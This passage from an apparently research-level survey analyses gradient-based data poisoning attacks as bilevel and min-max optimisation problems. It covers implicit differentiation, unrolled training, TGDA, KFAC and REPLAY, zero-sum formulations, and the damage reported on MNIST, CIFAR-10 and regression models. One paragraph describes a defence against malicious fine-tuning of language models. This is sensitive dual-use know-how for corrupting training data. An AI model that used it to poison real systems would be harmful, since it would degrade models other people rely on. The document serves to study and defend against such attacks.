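Dividing by ν magnifies any error in the two gradients, so a smaller ν is not always better. These errors can come from unfinished training or from estimating gradients on small random batches of data. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, analyzed the effect of this noise for strongly convex learners. Their method uses differences in another way, estimating Hv from the training gradient at points on either side of w in the direction v, but it faces the same trade-off. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, it needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ noisy gradients to find an ε-stationary point, compared with ε⁻⁴ for methods that also have noisy second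 derivatives. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 times as many, ignoring constants. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no method restricted to noisy first derivatives can improve the exponent without further assumptions. Assuming extra smoothness of the training loss in w brings the exponent closer to 4.

F²SA needs more evaluations when its gradients are noisy. Chen and Li's team report an earlier result that, with exact gradients, it needs only about ε⁻² evaluations, matching ordinary gradient ascent up to logarithmic factors. First-derivative methods also suit learners whose response takes too much computation to differentiate. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* uses a BOME-style method for this reason.

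### How an unfinished solve moves the stopping point

The implicit formula assumes that the learner has reached w\* and that v solves the linear system exactly. In practice the attacker has approximate weights ŵ and an approximate solution v̂. Salehi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning via Strategically Inexact Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound the resulting error in the hypergradient by

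c₁‖ŵ − w\*‖ + c₂‖Hv̂ − ∇U‖,

with H and ∇U taken at ŵ. If the training loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, c₂ is proportional to 1/μ, and c₁ contains a term in 1/μ². A nearly flat training loss therefore makes the hypergradient very sensitive to unfinished training.

Suppose the learner in the one-weight example starts at w = 0 and takes 20 gradient steps with learning rate 0.1. At δ = 0.5 it reaches 1.117 instead of the minimum at 1.2. If the attacker puts 1.117 into the implicit formula, the estimated hypergradient is −0.011, about a third of the true −0.032. The error is 0.021, within the bound of 0.027.

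An attacker who starts at δ = 0.5 and follows these estimates settles at δ ≈ 0.449, where the estimate is zero. The true slope of F there is −0.014, so the point fails the stationarity test at ε = 0.01. It is also not stationary for the 20-step objective F₂₀, whose slope there is +0.014, because the implicit formula ignores how δ affected the learner's path to ŵ. Because the gradient is biased, an attacker who began at the true local maximum, δ = 0.414, would leave it and do slightly less damage, whereas exact ascent with short steps never lowers F. If the learner trains for 60 steps instead, the attacker stops within 0.001 of 0.414.

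More generally, if the estimate is always within b of the true hypergradient, the true hypergradient may still be as large as b where the estimate is zero. Projection onto a convex budget never increases distances, so the gradient mapping is also off by at most b. An attacker who computes a gradient mapping of size 0.001 with a possible error of 0.05 has shown only that the attack is 0.051-stationary. More ascent steps cannot lower this bound below 0.05 if b stays the same.

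Salehi and Mukherjee's team prove a version of this for noisy gradients and no budget. Their bound on the squared size of the hypergradient has one term that shrinks with the number of outer steps and another that depends on a weighted average of the squared errors. Convergence to an exact stationary point therefore requires solving the inner problem more accurately as the search goes on. At the best rate they obtain, the hypergradient shrinks like k^(−1/4) after k outer steps, and the errors have to shrink at least that fast. In their image-restoration experiments, the schedule for inner-solve accuracy mattered more than the one for step sizes.

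For a strongly convex learner, this accuracy is affordable. Standard solvers reduce their error by a constant factor per iteration, so each further digit costs about the same. The attacker can also check the result without knowing w\*, because

‖ŵ − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(ŵ, δ)‖/μ.

In logistic regression with the penalty that Moreira Costa and colleagues study, μ is at least 2λ, so the attacker can compute the right-hand side. Neural networks generally have no known μ.

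Many algorithms save time by running neither solve to completion. They update the weights, v and δ together, taking about one step on each. The errors then affect one another, because a change in δ moves the minimum that the weights are approaching, and inaccurate weights give the wrong linear system. The convergence proof in *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2026) therefore has to bound the learner's error first, then the error in the linear system, and then the bias of the hypergradient.

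### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu and colleagues brought the implicit formula to neural networks in 2022 with an attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). The name refers to the total derivative, which includes the effect of δ on the weights. The attack computes v by conjugate gradient and, by default, alternates 20 learner steps with one attacker step.

Earlier attacks usually optimised poisoned points one by one. In TGDA, the attacker instead trains a second neural network, a generator that turns ordinary training examples into poisoned ones without changing their labels. The attacker optimises the generator's weights, so the computation per update does not grow with the number of poisoned points. However, the attacker can reach only the poisoned sets that the generator can produce, and a stationary point in the generator's weights need not be stationary when the attacker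 can change each pixel freely.

The main experiments added poisoned points equal to 3 percent of the training set and retrained the victim from scratch. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, TGDA lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a three-layer network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. The back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered it by 2.53, 0.37 and 0.09 points on the same models, and took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network, compared with 75 for TGDA. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 69.44 to 65.15 percent and that of ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, from 94.95 to 89.41 percent.

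Lu and colleagues also varied the number of attacker and learner steps on MNIST. When the learner never updated its weights during the attack, the three-layer network lost 0.02 points. One learner step per attacker step raised the loss to 1.01 points, and 20 learner steps raised it to 1.50, as one would expect if a learner closer to its minimum gives a better hypergradient. But the strongest attack, at 1.71 points, used 20 attacker steps per learner step and about ten times the computation. Taking 20 steps on both sides gave 1.19. A more accurate gradient improves the next step but does not determine which local maximum the ascent reaches.

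### The same attack with a different solver

The KFAC researchers reran TGDA, first with conjugate gradient and then with KFAC instead. They again used a generator, a 3 percent budget and 20 learner steps per attacker step, and retrained the victim on the poisoned data. They also ran BOME. The table gives the average drop in accuracy over five runs, in percentage points, and the time the attack took.

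| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | Conjugate gradient | KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) |
| Multilayer network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) |

On MNIST, the conjugate gradient results closely match those from 2022, so the rerun seems faithful there. Changing how the attacker approximates H⁻¹∇U nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression and multiplied the damage to the multilayer network by 2.7, in about half the time. The accuracy losses reported in 2022 were therefore well below the worst that a 3 percent budget allows, and a defender who used them to measure the model's robustness would have overestimated it.

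The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. In the 2022 experiment, conjugate gradient lowered accuracy by 4.29 points, more than KFAC did in the rerun, but that experiment used a different learning rate and started from a convolutional network with clean accuracy five points higher. KFAC was better under the rerun's settings, but this does not show that it finds stronger attacks on this model in general.

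The experiment also doesn't prove that KFAC's gradients were closer to the true hypergradient. The researchers measured test accuracy and running time, and they made a comparison with an exact inverse only in the linear regression test. KFAC also changes the length of the hypergradient, so with a fixed learning rate the attacker takes steps of a different size. A less accurate direction could also lead to a better local maximum by luck, although the improvement on all three models makes this less likely. Better curvature information is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require comparing the gradients on these networks with those from a very accurate linear solve.

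A second experiment in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* suggests that a better hypergradient does not guarantee the best attack. The attacker slightly alters every CIFAR-10 training image so that models learn little of use from them. A convolutional network trained on clean images reached 86.89 percent accuracy. An attack based on conjugate gradient reduced this to 57.32 percent, BOME to 26.34 and KFAC to 22.96. Error minimisation, an older method that does not solve the bilevel problem, reduced it to 21.83 percent in under half an hour, against 3.8 hours for KFAC. Its lead was larger on ResNet-18, where accuracy was 32.71 percent with error minimisation and 42.33 percent with KFAC. None of the hypergradient methods had therefore found the strongest possible attack.

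## The attacker's gradient when the learner takes a fixed number of steps

The implicit formula assumes that the learner trains to the minimum. Many learners instead stop after a fixed number of steps, T, and the attacker can then differentiate through those steps. Each step of gradient descent is an explicit formula, so the weights after T steps are a function of δ, and the chain rule gives their derivative. This method, called unrolling, does not require the learner to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible.

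Write Z_t for the derivative of the weights w_t with respect to δ, a table with a row for each weight and a column for each coordinate of δ. Differentiating the update w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇ℓ(w_t, δ) gives

Z_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) Z_t − ηJ_t,

where H_t and J_t are the Hessian and the mixed second derivatives at w_t. The term with Z_t carries forward what the poison did to earlier steps, and −ηJ_t adds its direct effect on the current one. The recursion starts from Z_0 = 0, because the starting weights do not depend on the poison. After T steps,

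∇F_T(δ) = Z_Tᵀ ∇U(w_T).

If training converges, Z stops changing, and setting Z_{t+1} = Z_t gives back the implicit formula, Z = −H⁻¹J.

Before that, the two can differ greatly. In the one-weight example at δ = 0.5, with learning rate 0.1 and a start at w = 0, the recursion gives a derivative of 0.1 after one step, 0.17 after two and 0.041 after 20. The exact learner's derivative is −0.16. The gradient of F₂₀ is therefore +0.005, while that of F is −0.032, so the two attackers move δ in opposite directions. Both gradients are correct, F₂₀'s for a victim that takes 20 steps and F's for the exact learner.

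### Forward and reverse accumulation

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe two ways to evaluate the recursion. Forward accumulation updates Z_t alongside training, without revisiting earlier steps. Z_t needs a column for every coordinate of δ, so this method is much better suited to tuning a learning rate than to altering images.

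Reverse accumulation trains the model first and then works backwards through the training steps, using only vectors. It starts with p = ∇U(w_T) and g = 0. At each step from T − 1 down to 0, it subtracts ηJ_tᵀp from g and then replaces p with (I − ηH_t)p. At the end, g is the gradient. This takes a small multiple of the computation in one training run, however many coordinates δ has. The difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the weights from every step in reverse order.

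One way to save memory is checkpointing, which stores the weights only every √T steps and recomputes the rest, roughly doubling the running time (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018, *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*). Engstrom and colleagues apply the same idea recursively in REPLAY, which splits training into k segments, then splits each segment again. It holds about k·log_k(T) states but requires 1 + log_k(T) training runs. The table shows the memory needed for a network with 10 million weights trained for 10,000 steps, when the attacker controls 3 million pixel values. The figures include only the stored weights or derivatives, at four bytes per number.

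| Method | Memory | Work | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 120 terabytes | about 3 million training runs | yes |
| Reverse, storing every step | 400 gigabytes | a small multiple of one run | yes |
| Reverse, checkpoint every 100 steps | 8 gigabytes | about twice the previous row | yes |
| REPLAY with k = 10 | 1.6 gigabytes | 5 runs plus the backward pass | yes |
| Reverse through the last 100 steps only | 4 gigabytes | little more than one run | no |

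An older approach is to store almost nothing and run training backwards. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) does this for gradient descent with momentum, and cuts memory by a factor of 200 when the momentum is 0.9. Engstrom and colleagues object that plain gradient descent is not reversible and that rounding errors cause problems in practice.

*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) uses forward accumulation but computes derivatives along only a few random directions in δ. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average and needs little memory, but it is noisy. With one direction of random signs, the expected squared error is roughly the squared length of the gradient times the number of coordinates in δ.

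### Smooth on paper, uninformative in practice

If ℓ and U are smooth enough, so is F_T, because it is a composition of T smooth steps. The guarantee for projected ascent then applies when the budget is bounded. Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the size of the smoothness constant.

Suppose that no entry of the recursion can push Z by more than ηC in one step, where C bounds the size of J_t. If every training step contracts, meaning that I − ηH_t shrinks all vectors by a factor of at most ρ < 1, then

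‖Z_T‖ ≤ ηC(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ηC/(1 − ρ).

For a loss with curvature of at least μ and a learning rate η of at most 1/L, ρ is 1 − ημ and the bound is C/μ. The bound does not grow with the number of steps T, so a long training run is no harder to differentiate accurately than a short one.

On a nonconvex loss, the curvature can be as low as −L, and a step can then stretch differences by 1 + ηL. The bound becomes

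‖Z_T‖ ≤ (C/L)[(1 + ηL)^T − 1].

With η = 0.01, L = 10 and T = 100, the factor (1 + ηL)^T is about 13,800. The second derivative of F_T contains Z_T squared, so the bound on its smoothness constant grows like (1 + ηL)^(2T), which is about 190 million here. The number of ascent steps in the stationarity guarantee is proportional to that constant, and the safe step length is inversely proportional to it. These worst cases require strong negative curvature along the same directions throughout training, but they show that a function can satisfy every condition of the theorem even if its gradient approximates its changes only over a tiny distance.

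Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients through standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They therefore looked for better-behaved routines using a measure they call metasmoothness. To compute it, they train three models: one on the original data, one with a small random perturbation and one with twice that perturbation. The measure depends on whether each weight moves in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. It counts the weights that move most more heavily and ranges from −1 to 1.

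On a small image classifier, wider layers, normalisation before the nonlinearities and a scaled-down final layer all improved the smoothness measure, with a slight drop in accuracy. Gradient ascent also raised the loss most on the smoother training routines. This makes the attack workable, but the attacker has chosen a learner whose gradient is useful, and the victim may train differently.

### When training diverges

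The one-weight example shows how much the number of steps and the learning rate can matter. Starting from w = 0, the weight after T steps is

w_T = w\*(δ)[1 − r^T], with r = 1 − η(1 + δ²).

Training converges if r lies between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, it diverges once |δ| exceeds √7, or about 2.65, which is within the attacker's budget. At both ends of the budget r = −1.5, so each step flips the sign of the error and makes it 50% larger.

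After 10 steps, the clean loss is about 53 at δ = −3 and 280 at δ = 3. The exactly trained learner is hurt most at δ = −2.414, where its loss is 0.729, and suffers a loss of only 0.18 at δ = 3. The stationary points have moved as well. With sufficiently short steps, ascent on F₁₀ stops at one of four maxima:

| Maximum | Clean loss after 10 steps | Starting points that lead there |
|---|---|---|
| δ = −3 | 53 | below −2.79 |
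| δ ≈ −2.28 | 0.727 | between −2.79 and 0.06 |
| δ ≈ 0.47 | 0.015 | between 0.06 and 1 |
| δ = 3 | 280 | above 1 |

The requirement that the attacker's steps be "sufficiently short" is now a serious restriction, because the second derivative of F₁₀ at δ = 3 is about 97,000, whereas F has a smoothness constant of 2. For ε = 0.01, the guarantee's upper limit is more than 500 billion steps. A plot shows the maximum when there is only one variable, and a solver can encode each training step exactly when the run is short, but an attacker with only a gradient can use neither method.

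The figure of 280 may also overstate the harm, because a victim would notice the training loss exploding and probably lower the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the learner reaches its minimum at δ = 3 in a single step, and the same attack causes a loss of 0.18. An optimum of F_T can depend on a detail of the training procedure that the victim is free to change.

### Differentiating only part of the run

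Some attackers unroll training to approximate the exact learner's gradient. For them, the gap between Z_t and −H⁻¹J is an error, and it can grow before it shrinks. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Curse of Unrolling* that, for quadratic losses, a larger learning rate makes the derivative converge faster in the end but can lengthen the initial phase in which the error grows. That phase can last for a number of steps proportional to the condition number.

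Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis beyond quadratics. If each step contracts by ρ, they bound the error of the derivative after t steps by

ρ^t z₀ + tρ^(t−1) Γ e₀.

Here z₀ is the initial error of the derivative, e₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, and Γ reflects how fast the derivatives of the update change as the weights move. The factor t causes the temporary growth. In the example at δ = 0.5 with learning rate 0.1, the bound is exact, and the error after t steps is 0.16 × 0.875^t + 0.12 × t × 0.875^(t−1). It rises from 0.16 to 0.44 after six steps and does not fall below its starting value until step 23.

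The growing term comes from derivatives taken while the weights are far from the minimum, so Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the derivative calculation. The computation this saves can be used for more training. If differentiating a step takes three times as much computation as running it, the 20 fully differentiated steps in the example take as much computation as 44 training steps with only the last 12 differentiated. Switching to the latter reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.037.

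Starting each run from the previous run's final weights has a similar effect, because it makes e₀ small. Both tricks suit an attacker who cares about F. But if the victim actually takes 20 steps from fresh weights, the correct derivative is the one given by the full recursion, including its early steps.

Shaban and colleagues instead measured the error relative to the gradient of F_T. They run all T steps but stop the backward pass after K of them. For a strongly convex loss with η ≤ 1/L, the bias is at most proportional to (1 − ημ)^K/(ημ), so the K needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. A smaller ημ requires a larger K. Ten steps shrink the factor (1 − ημ)^K to 0.26 when ημ is 0.125, as in the example, but only to 0.99 when ημ is 0.001. Once training has converged, keeping the last K steps is the same as keeping K terms of the Neumann series.

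They also prove that truncated gradients can reach an exact stationary point, even with K = 1, under stronger conditions. These include a long enough training run and an outer objective that does not depend too strongly on δ except through the weights. Poisoning usually satisfies the second condition, since U depends only on w. However, the theorem also assumes that J_t has full rank, so that the attacker can push the weights in every direction. An interior point is then stationary only where ∇U is zero, and if the clean loss is convex, the weights there are the least harmful ones. In the one-weight example, J = 0 at both interior maxima of F, which violates the assumption. The bias bound is therefore more relevant to an attacker than the convergence theorem.

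A cruder shortcut keeps the final gradient and drops the chained factors (I − ηH_t) altogether. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses it for defence. The defender chooses the starting weights θ of a language model, the attacker fine-tunes them on harmful data, and the defender wants the result to remain safe. The exact gradient in θ is the product of all the factors times the gradient of the safety loss at the fine-tuned weights. The defender uses only the latter, after T_train simulated steps instead of the T_test steps that a real attacker will take. For small η and T_train ≤ T_test, the relative error is at most

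η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + O(η²),

where M₋ and M₊ are the smoothness constants of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G bounds the ratio of their gradients.

The M₋ term comes from the dropped factors and remains even when the step numbers match. The experiments simulated 300 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and tested against attacks of 2,000 steps. If both smoothness constants were 10 and G were 1, the bound would be about 0.2 for the dropped factors plus 0.17 for the mismatch. Robustness improved quickly as the researchers raised the simulated steps from 50 to 300, with smaller gains beyond that. This fits the bound but does not show that lower gradient error caused the improvement, since more steps also expose the defender to a stronger attack. The shortcut can give a poisoner an inaccurate gradient. In the example with 20 steps, setting every factor to 1 gives a derivative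 of 0.49 instead of 0.041.

### A regression attack that unrolls training

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use reverse accumulation against models that predict a number, such as a house price. To raise the error on validation data without being caught, the attacker maximizes α times that error minus (1 − α) times a detectability risk, with both scaled to comparable sizes. The risk term keeps poisoned points within a plausible distance of the clean regression line. Lowering α makes the attack stealthier and less damaging.

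The experiments used four data sets with between 253 and 9,868 training points. For linear regression, the learner took 30 to 70 steps and the attacker 50 to 120. For neural networks with two small hidden layers, tested on two of the data sets, the learner took 90 to 100 steps and the attacker 80 to 150. The attacker replaced up to 45 percent of the training points in batches, fixing each one before starting the next. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

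Existing defences worked poorly against the stealthy attacks and often left the model worse than no defence. Even against attacks that ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15 percent of the data was poisoned. BayesClean, the researchers' own defence, rejects points that lie too far from a Bayesian model's predictions relative to the model's uncertainty. It did better than most of the other defences once the poisoned share exceeded roughly 20 to 30 percent.

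These experiments match the theory of F_T unusually closely. The victim trains on the full data set at every step, with the number of steps and learning rate that the attacker assumed, and the linear models always start from zero. The experiments therefore measure damage to the same learner that the attacker differentiated through, and they are weaker evidence about a victim who trains for longer.

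The ascent is not guaranteed to reach a stationary point. The attacker rescales each gradient to a fixed length of 0.9, so the steps do not shrink near a maximum, and the search ends after a preset number of rounds. The attacker also fixes the batches one by one. Later batches change the model and therefore the gradient for earlier ones, so the complete poisoned set might not be stationary even if every batch were stationary when the attacker fixed it.

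### After retraining

F_T also depends on the starting weights and, if the learner uses small batches, on the order of the data, so changing the random seed can change the function. In the one-weight example with learning rate 0.1, the 20-step objective for a learner who starts at w = 0 has a local maximum at δ ≈ 0.526. If the victim starts at w = 2 instead, the slope at that δ is −0.078, so the point fails the stationarity test at ε = 0.01. More training removes the difference in this example because both learners converge to the same w\*. But a neural network has many minima, and different seeds can lead to different ones no matter how long training lasts.

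Attackers noticed this early. MetaPoison (2020) unrolled only a couple of steps at a time but averaged the gradient over many networks at different stages of training. Later work on sharpness-aware poisoning optimised the poison against the weights near the trained model's that were least favourable to the attack, in the hope that the effect would survive retraining.

Engstrom and colleagues train a new model from random weights on freshly shuffled data at every step of the attack. REPLAY requires each run to be repeatable, so it fixes the random choices within a run, but they change between runs. The procedure is in effect noisy gradient ascent on the average of F_T over seeds. A stationary point of the average need not be stationary for any single seed, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. The fall in accuracy to 78 percent is not tuned to a single run, since each point on their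 accuracy curve comes from a newly trained model.

They also put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard classifier, without the modifications for metasmoothness, and its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent. The attack kept most of its effect, and the drop was about four points smaller than for the learner it was built for. But the drop doesn't show the slope, which is how the harm would change if the images changed slightly. An attack can transfer well even when a small change to the images would do considerably more harm to the new classifier.

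## The zero-sum version of the attack with a convex learner

With implicit differentiation and unrolling, most of the attacker's computation goes into finding how the trained weights change with the data. In the zero-sum form, the attacker avoids this by maximising the value function V(δ), the lowest training loss the learner can reach.

In *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues write poisoning in this zero-sum form, with a limit on how far each training example may move. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) applies this formulation to logistic regression, and researchers who design min-max algorithms still use that attack as a test problem.

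### Why the gradient needs no second derivatives

The perturbation affects V directly, through the data, and indirectly, through the weights. By the chain rule,

∇V(δ) = ∂ℓ/∂δ + (dw\*/dδ)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂w,

with both derivatives of ℓ taken at w\*. But w\* minimises ℓ, so ∂ℓ/∂w is zero there and the second term vanishes:

∇V(δ) = ∂ℓ(w\*(δ), δ)/∂δ.

By the envelope theorem, the attacker can train the model, hold its weights fixed and differentiate the training loss with respect to the data. Changing the data does move the optimal weights, but near a minimum a small movement of the weights leaves the loss almost unchanged. This shortcut fails for the hyper-objective F because w\* does not minimise U.

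In the one-weight example, ∂ℓ/∂δ = w(wδ − 1). At δ = 0.5 the learner reaches w\* = 1.2, which gives a slope of −0.48. Substituting w\*(δ) into the training loss gives

V(δ) = ½(δ − 1)²/(1 + δ²), with V′(δ) = (δ² − 1)/(1 + δ²)²,

and this derivative is also −0.48 at δ = 0.5.

Unfinished training also causes a smaller gradient error here. After 20 steps the learner has reached 1.117 instead of 1.2, and the envelope formula gives −0.493, an error of 3 percent. With the same weights, the implicit formula gave only a third of the true hypergradient.

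Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) prove in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* that, for a strongly convex learner, the formula holds and V has smoothness constant at most 2κL. Here L bounds how fast the gradient of ℓ changes when w and δ move together, μ is the learner's minimum curvature, and κ = L/μ is the condition number. The usual guarantee for gradient ascent then applies to V. If several weight settings tie for the minimum, V may have kinks, where its gradient does not exist.

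### What the attacker gives up

V′ is positive for δ < −1, negative for −1 < δ < 1, and positive for δ > 1. Ascent on V with short steps from any start below 1 therefore ends at δ = −1, the global maximum of V. The table shows the two parts of the training loss at the learner's minimum.

| δ | Training loss V | Clean point | Poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.414 | 0.854 | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
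| 0.414 | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.020 |

At δ = −1, half of the training loss comes from the poisoned point, and loss on that point does the victim no harm. The clean loss is 0.5, about 31 percent below the 0.729 at the true bilevel optimum. The slope of F at δ = −1 is −0.5, which is far from stationary, so decreasing δ slightly would increase the damage.

In this example, ascending the simpler objective V can lead to a better attack than ascending F, the attacker's true objective. An attacker who starts at δ = 0.5 and follows the hypergradient stops at 0.414, with a clean loss of 0.021. Ascent on V from the same start passes through 0.414 and ends at −1, where the clean loss is 23 times as large. If the attacker then switches to the hypergradient, the ascent continues to the global maximum of F at −2.414. Other problems may not behave this way.

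### When training loss is a fair stand-in

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the min-max form a firmer justification. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang use it to bound the loss that poison can cause when a defender discards outliers and trains a linear classifier on the rest. With enough data and regularisation, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training points. V is an upper bound on this clean loss, as in the one-weight example. The difference between them is the model's loss on the poison, so V is a good substitute for clean loss when the learner fits the poisoned points well.

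To build the attack, the attacker repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model. Each model also gives an upper bound on V, since the learner's minimum loss cannot exceed the loss at any fixed weights. In the one-weight example, w = 0 gives a training loss of 1 for every δ, which proves that no perturbation can beat δ = −1 in the zero-sum form.

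The experiments used support vector machines on two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. Unless there was very little poison, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, and its clean loss nearly matched the upper bound. On these tasks the zero-sum attack also did more damage than gradient ascent on the test loss, which seemed to get stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu had said that their attacker's cost function was convex, which would have ruled out poor local optima, but Steinhardt and colleagues report that Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect. Mei and Zhu's attacks on support vector machines may therefore also be only locally optimal.

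The substitution is weaker when there is so little poison that the learner can ignore it. It is also unjustified when the attacker can alter every training example, as in Razaviyayn and Huang's formulation, because no clean points remain in the training loss. The error-minimisation attack that beat the hypergradient methods on CIFAR-10 is a counterexample, because it lowers the training loss instead of raising it.

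In *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025), the attacker corrupts 10 percent of the training data, and the paper's new algorithms produce lower test accuracy than the baselines after 200 iterations. This is evidence of a stronger attack in those runs, but the convergence theory covers only the training loss, so it does not predict which algorithm will lower test accuracy the most.

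### From max-min to nonconvex-concave

Most of the literature puts the minimisation on the outside. Multiplying the attacker's objective by −1 gives the equivalent problem

minimise over δ the maximum over w of −ℓ(w, δ).

If the training loss ℓ is convex in the weights, −ℓ is concave in them but need not be convex in δ, so the problem is nonconvex-concave. *Zeroth-Order primal-dual Alternating Projection Gradient Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2024) points out that the objective in poisoned logistic regression is concave in the weights and becomes strongly concave when a penalty on their size is added. A neural network's training loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantees below do not extend to it.

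For learners without strong convexity, the theory also requires a convex, bounded set of allowed weights, with diameter D. The gradient of ℓ must have a finite smoothness constant L in w and δ jointly. Linear models multiply weights by features, so L may be infinite if the weights can grow without limit. A penalty of λ‖w‖² solves this problem by bounding the trained weights. At w = 0, the average logistic loss is log 2 whatever features the attacker chooses, so the trained weights must satisfy λ‖w\*‖² ≤ log 2. For λ = 0.01, their length is at most 8.3, and the attacker can restrict the weights to a ball of that radius without changing V. Moreira Costa and colleagues also derive a global bound on the weights, which they need for their exact reformulation.

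### Two kinds of stationary point

A kink can make a nearly optimal attack look far from stationary. Suppose that the training set consists of one poisoned point with label 1 and feature δ, and that both δ and the learner's weight must lie between −1 and 1. The training loss is ½(wδ − 1)². The best weight is 1 when δ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so

V(δ) = ½(1 − |δ|)².

At δ = 0, every weight performs equally badly and V has a sharp peak. An attack at δ = 0.001 does almost as much damage as possible, but the slope of V there is −0.999.

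The Moreau envelope smooths out the kink. For an attacker who maximises V, it is

V_env(δ) = the maximum of V(z) − L‖z − δ‖² over z in Δ.

The attacker may move from δ to a better point z, with a penalty for the distance. If ẑ is the best choice, the envelope's gradient has size 2L‖ẑ − δ‖, and δ is ε-stationary for the value function when this size is at most ε. In the kinked example, L = 4 and the best choice from δ = 0.001 is ẑ = 0, so the gradient has size 0.008 and δ is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01. Lin and colleagues show that if δ is ε-stationary, there is a point within ε/(2L) of it where V has a generalised slope of size at most ε. At a peak, the generalised slopes cover every value between the slopes on the two sides, so they include zero.

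The other notion is a joint stationary pair (δ, w), where neither the attacker nor the learner can make a first-order improvement above ε while the other stays fixed. Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, call this "game stationarity" and call the value-function version "optimisation stationarity".

The w in a joint pair can be far from the one the victim would reach by retraining. In the kinked example, at δ = 0.01 and w = 0, the attacker's slope is zero and the learner's is −0.01, so the pair passes at ε = 0.01. But the learner's best reply to this δ is w = 1, where the attacker's slope is −0.99. The training loss is so flat in w that a small gradient is weak evidence that w is near the minimum. The envelope test gives a gradient of 0.08 and rejects the point.

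Lin and colleagues give conversions in both directions. An attacker who has a stationary point of V can obtain a joint pair of similar accuracy by training the learner further, using about ε⁻² more gradient evaluations. In the other direction, the pair must be accurate to roughly ε² to guarantee accuracy of order ε for V. The value-function guarantee is therefore more useful if the victim will retrain to the minimum.

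### How many gradients each guarantee takes

Results from 2026 settle most of the worst-case counts. An exact gradient uses the whole training set, while a noisy one uses a random example. The numbers in brackets are for ε = 0.01 and κ = 100 and leave out the other constants.

| Learner | Gradients | Stationary for V | Joint stationary pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | exact | ε⁻³ (10⁶) | ε^(−5/2) (10⁵) |
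| Convex | noisy | ε⁻⁶ (10¹²) | ε⁻⁵ (10¹⁰) |
| Strongly convex | exact | √κ ε⁻² (10⁵) | √κ ε⁻² (10⁵) |
| Strongly convex | noisy | κ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) | κ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) |

Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, gave the best rate at the time for joint pairs with exact gradients, about ε^(−3.5). Later methods came within logarithmic factors of the rates in the first row, but nobody knew whether the difference between the two notions' rates was real. Pan and colleagues prove that it is by showing that no deterministic method that uses only function values and gradients can improve either exponent, and they give an algorithm that attains both. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, attain the same exponents with at most three gradient evaluations per iteration,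 and their method also gives the strongly convex rate in the third row.

Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that, with noisy gradients, the ε⁻⁶ count for V is unavoidable for zero-respecting methods, which leave a variable at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry for it. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) prove the same for κε⁻⁴ in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*. The joint-pair counts with noise come from an algorithm in *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For the merely convex learner, the ε⁻⁵ count is an upper bound, and a further assumption about the noise lowers it to ε^(−9/2).

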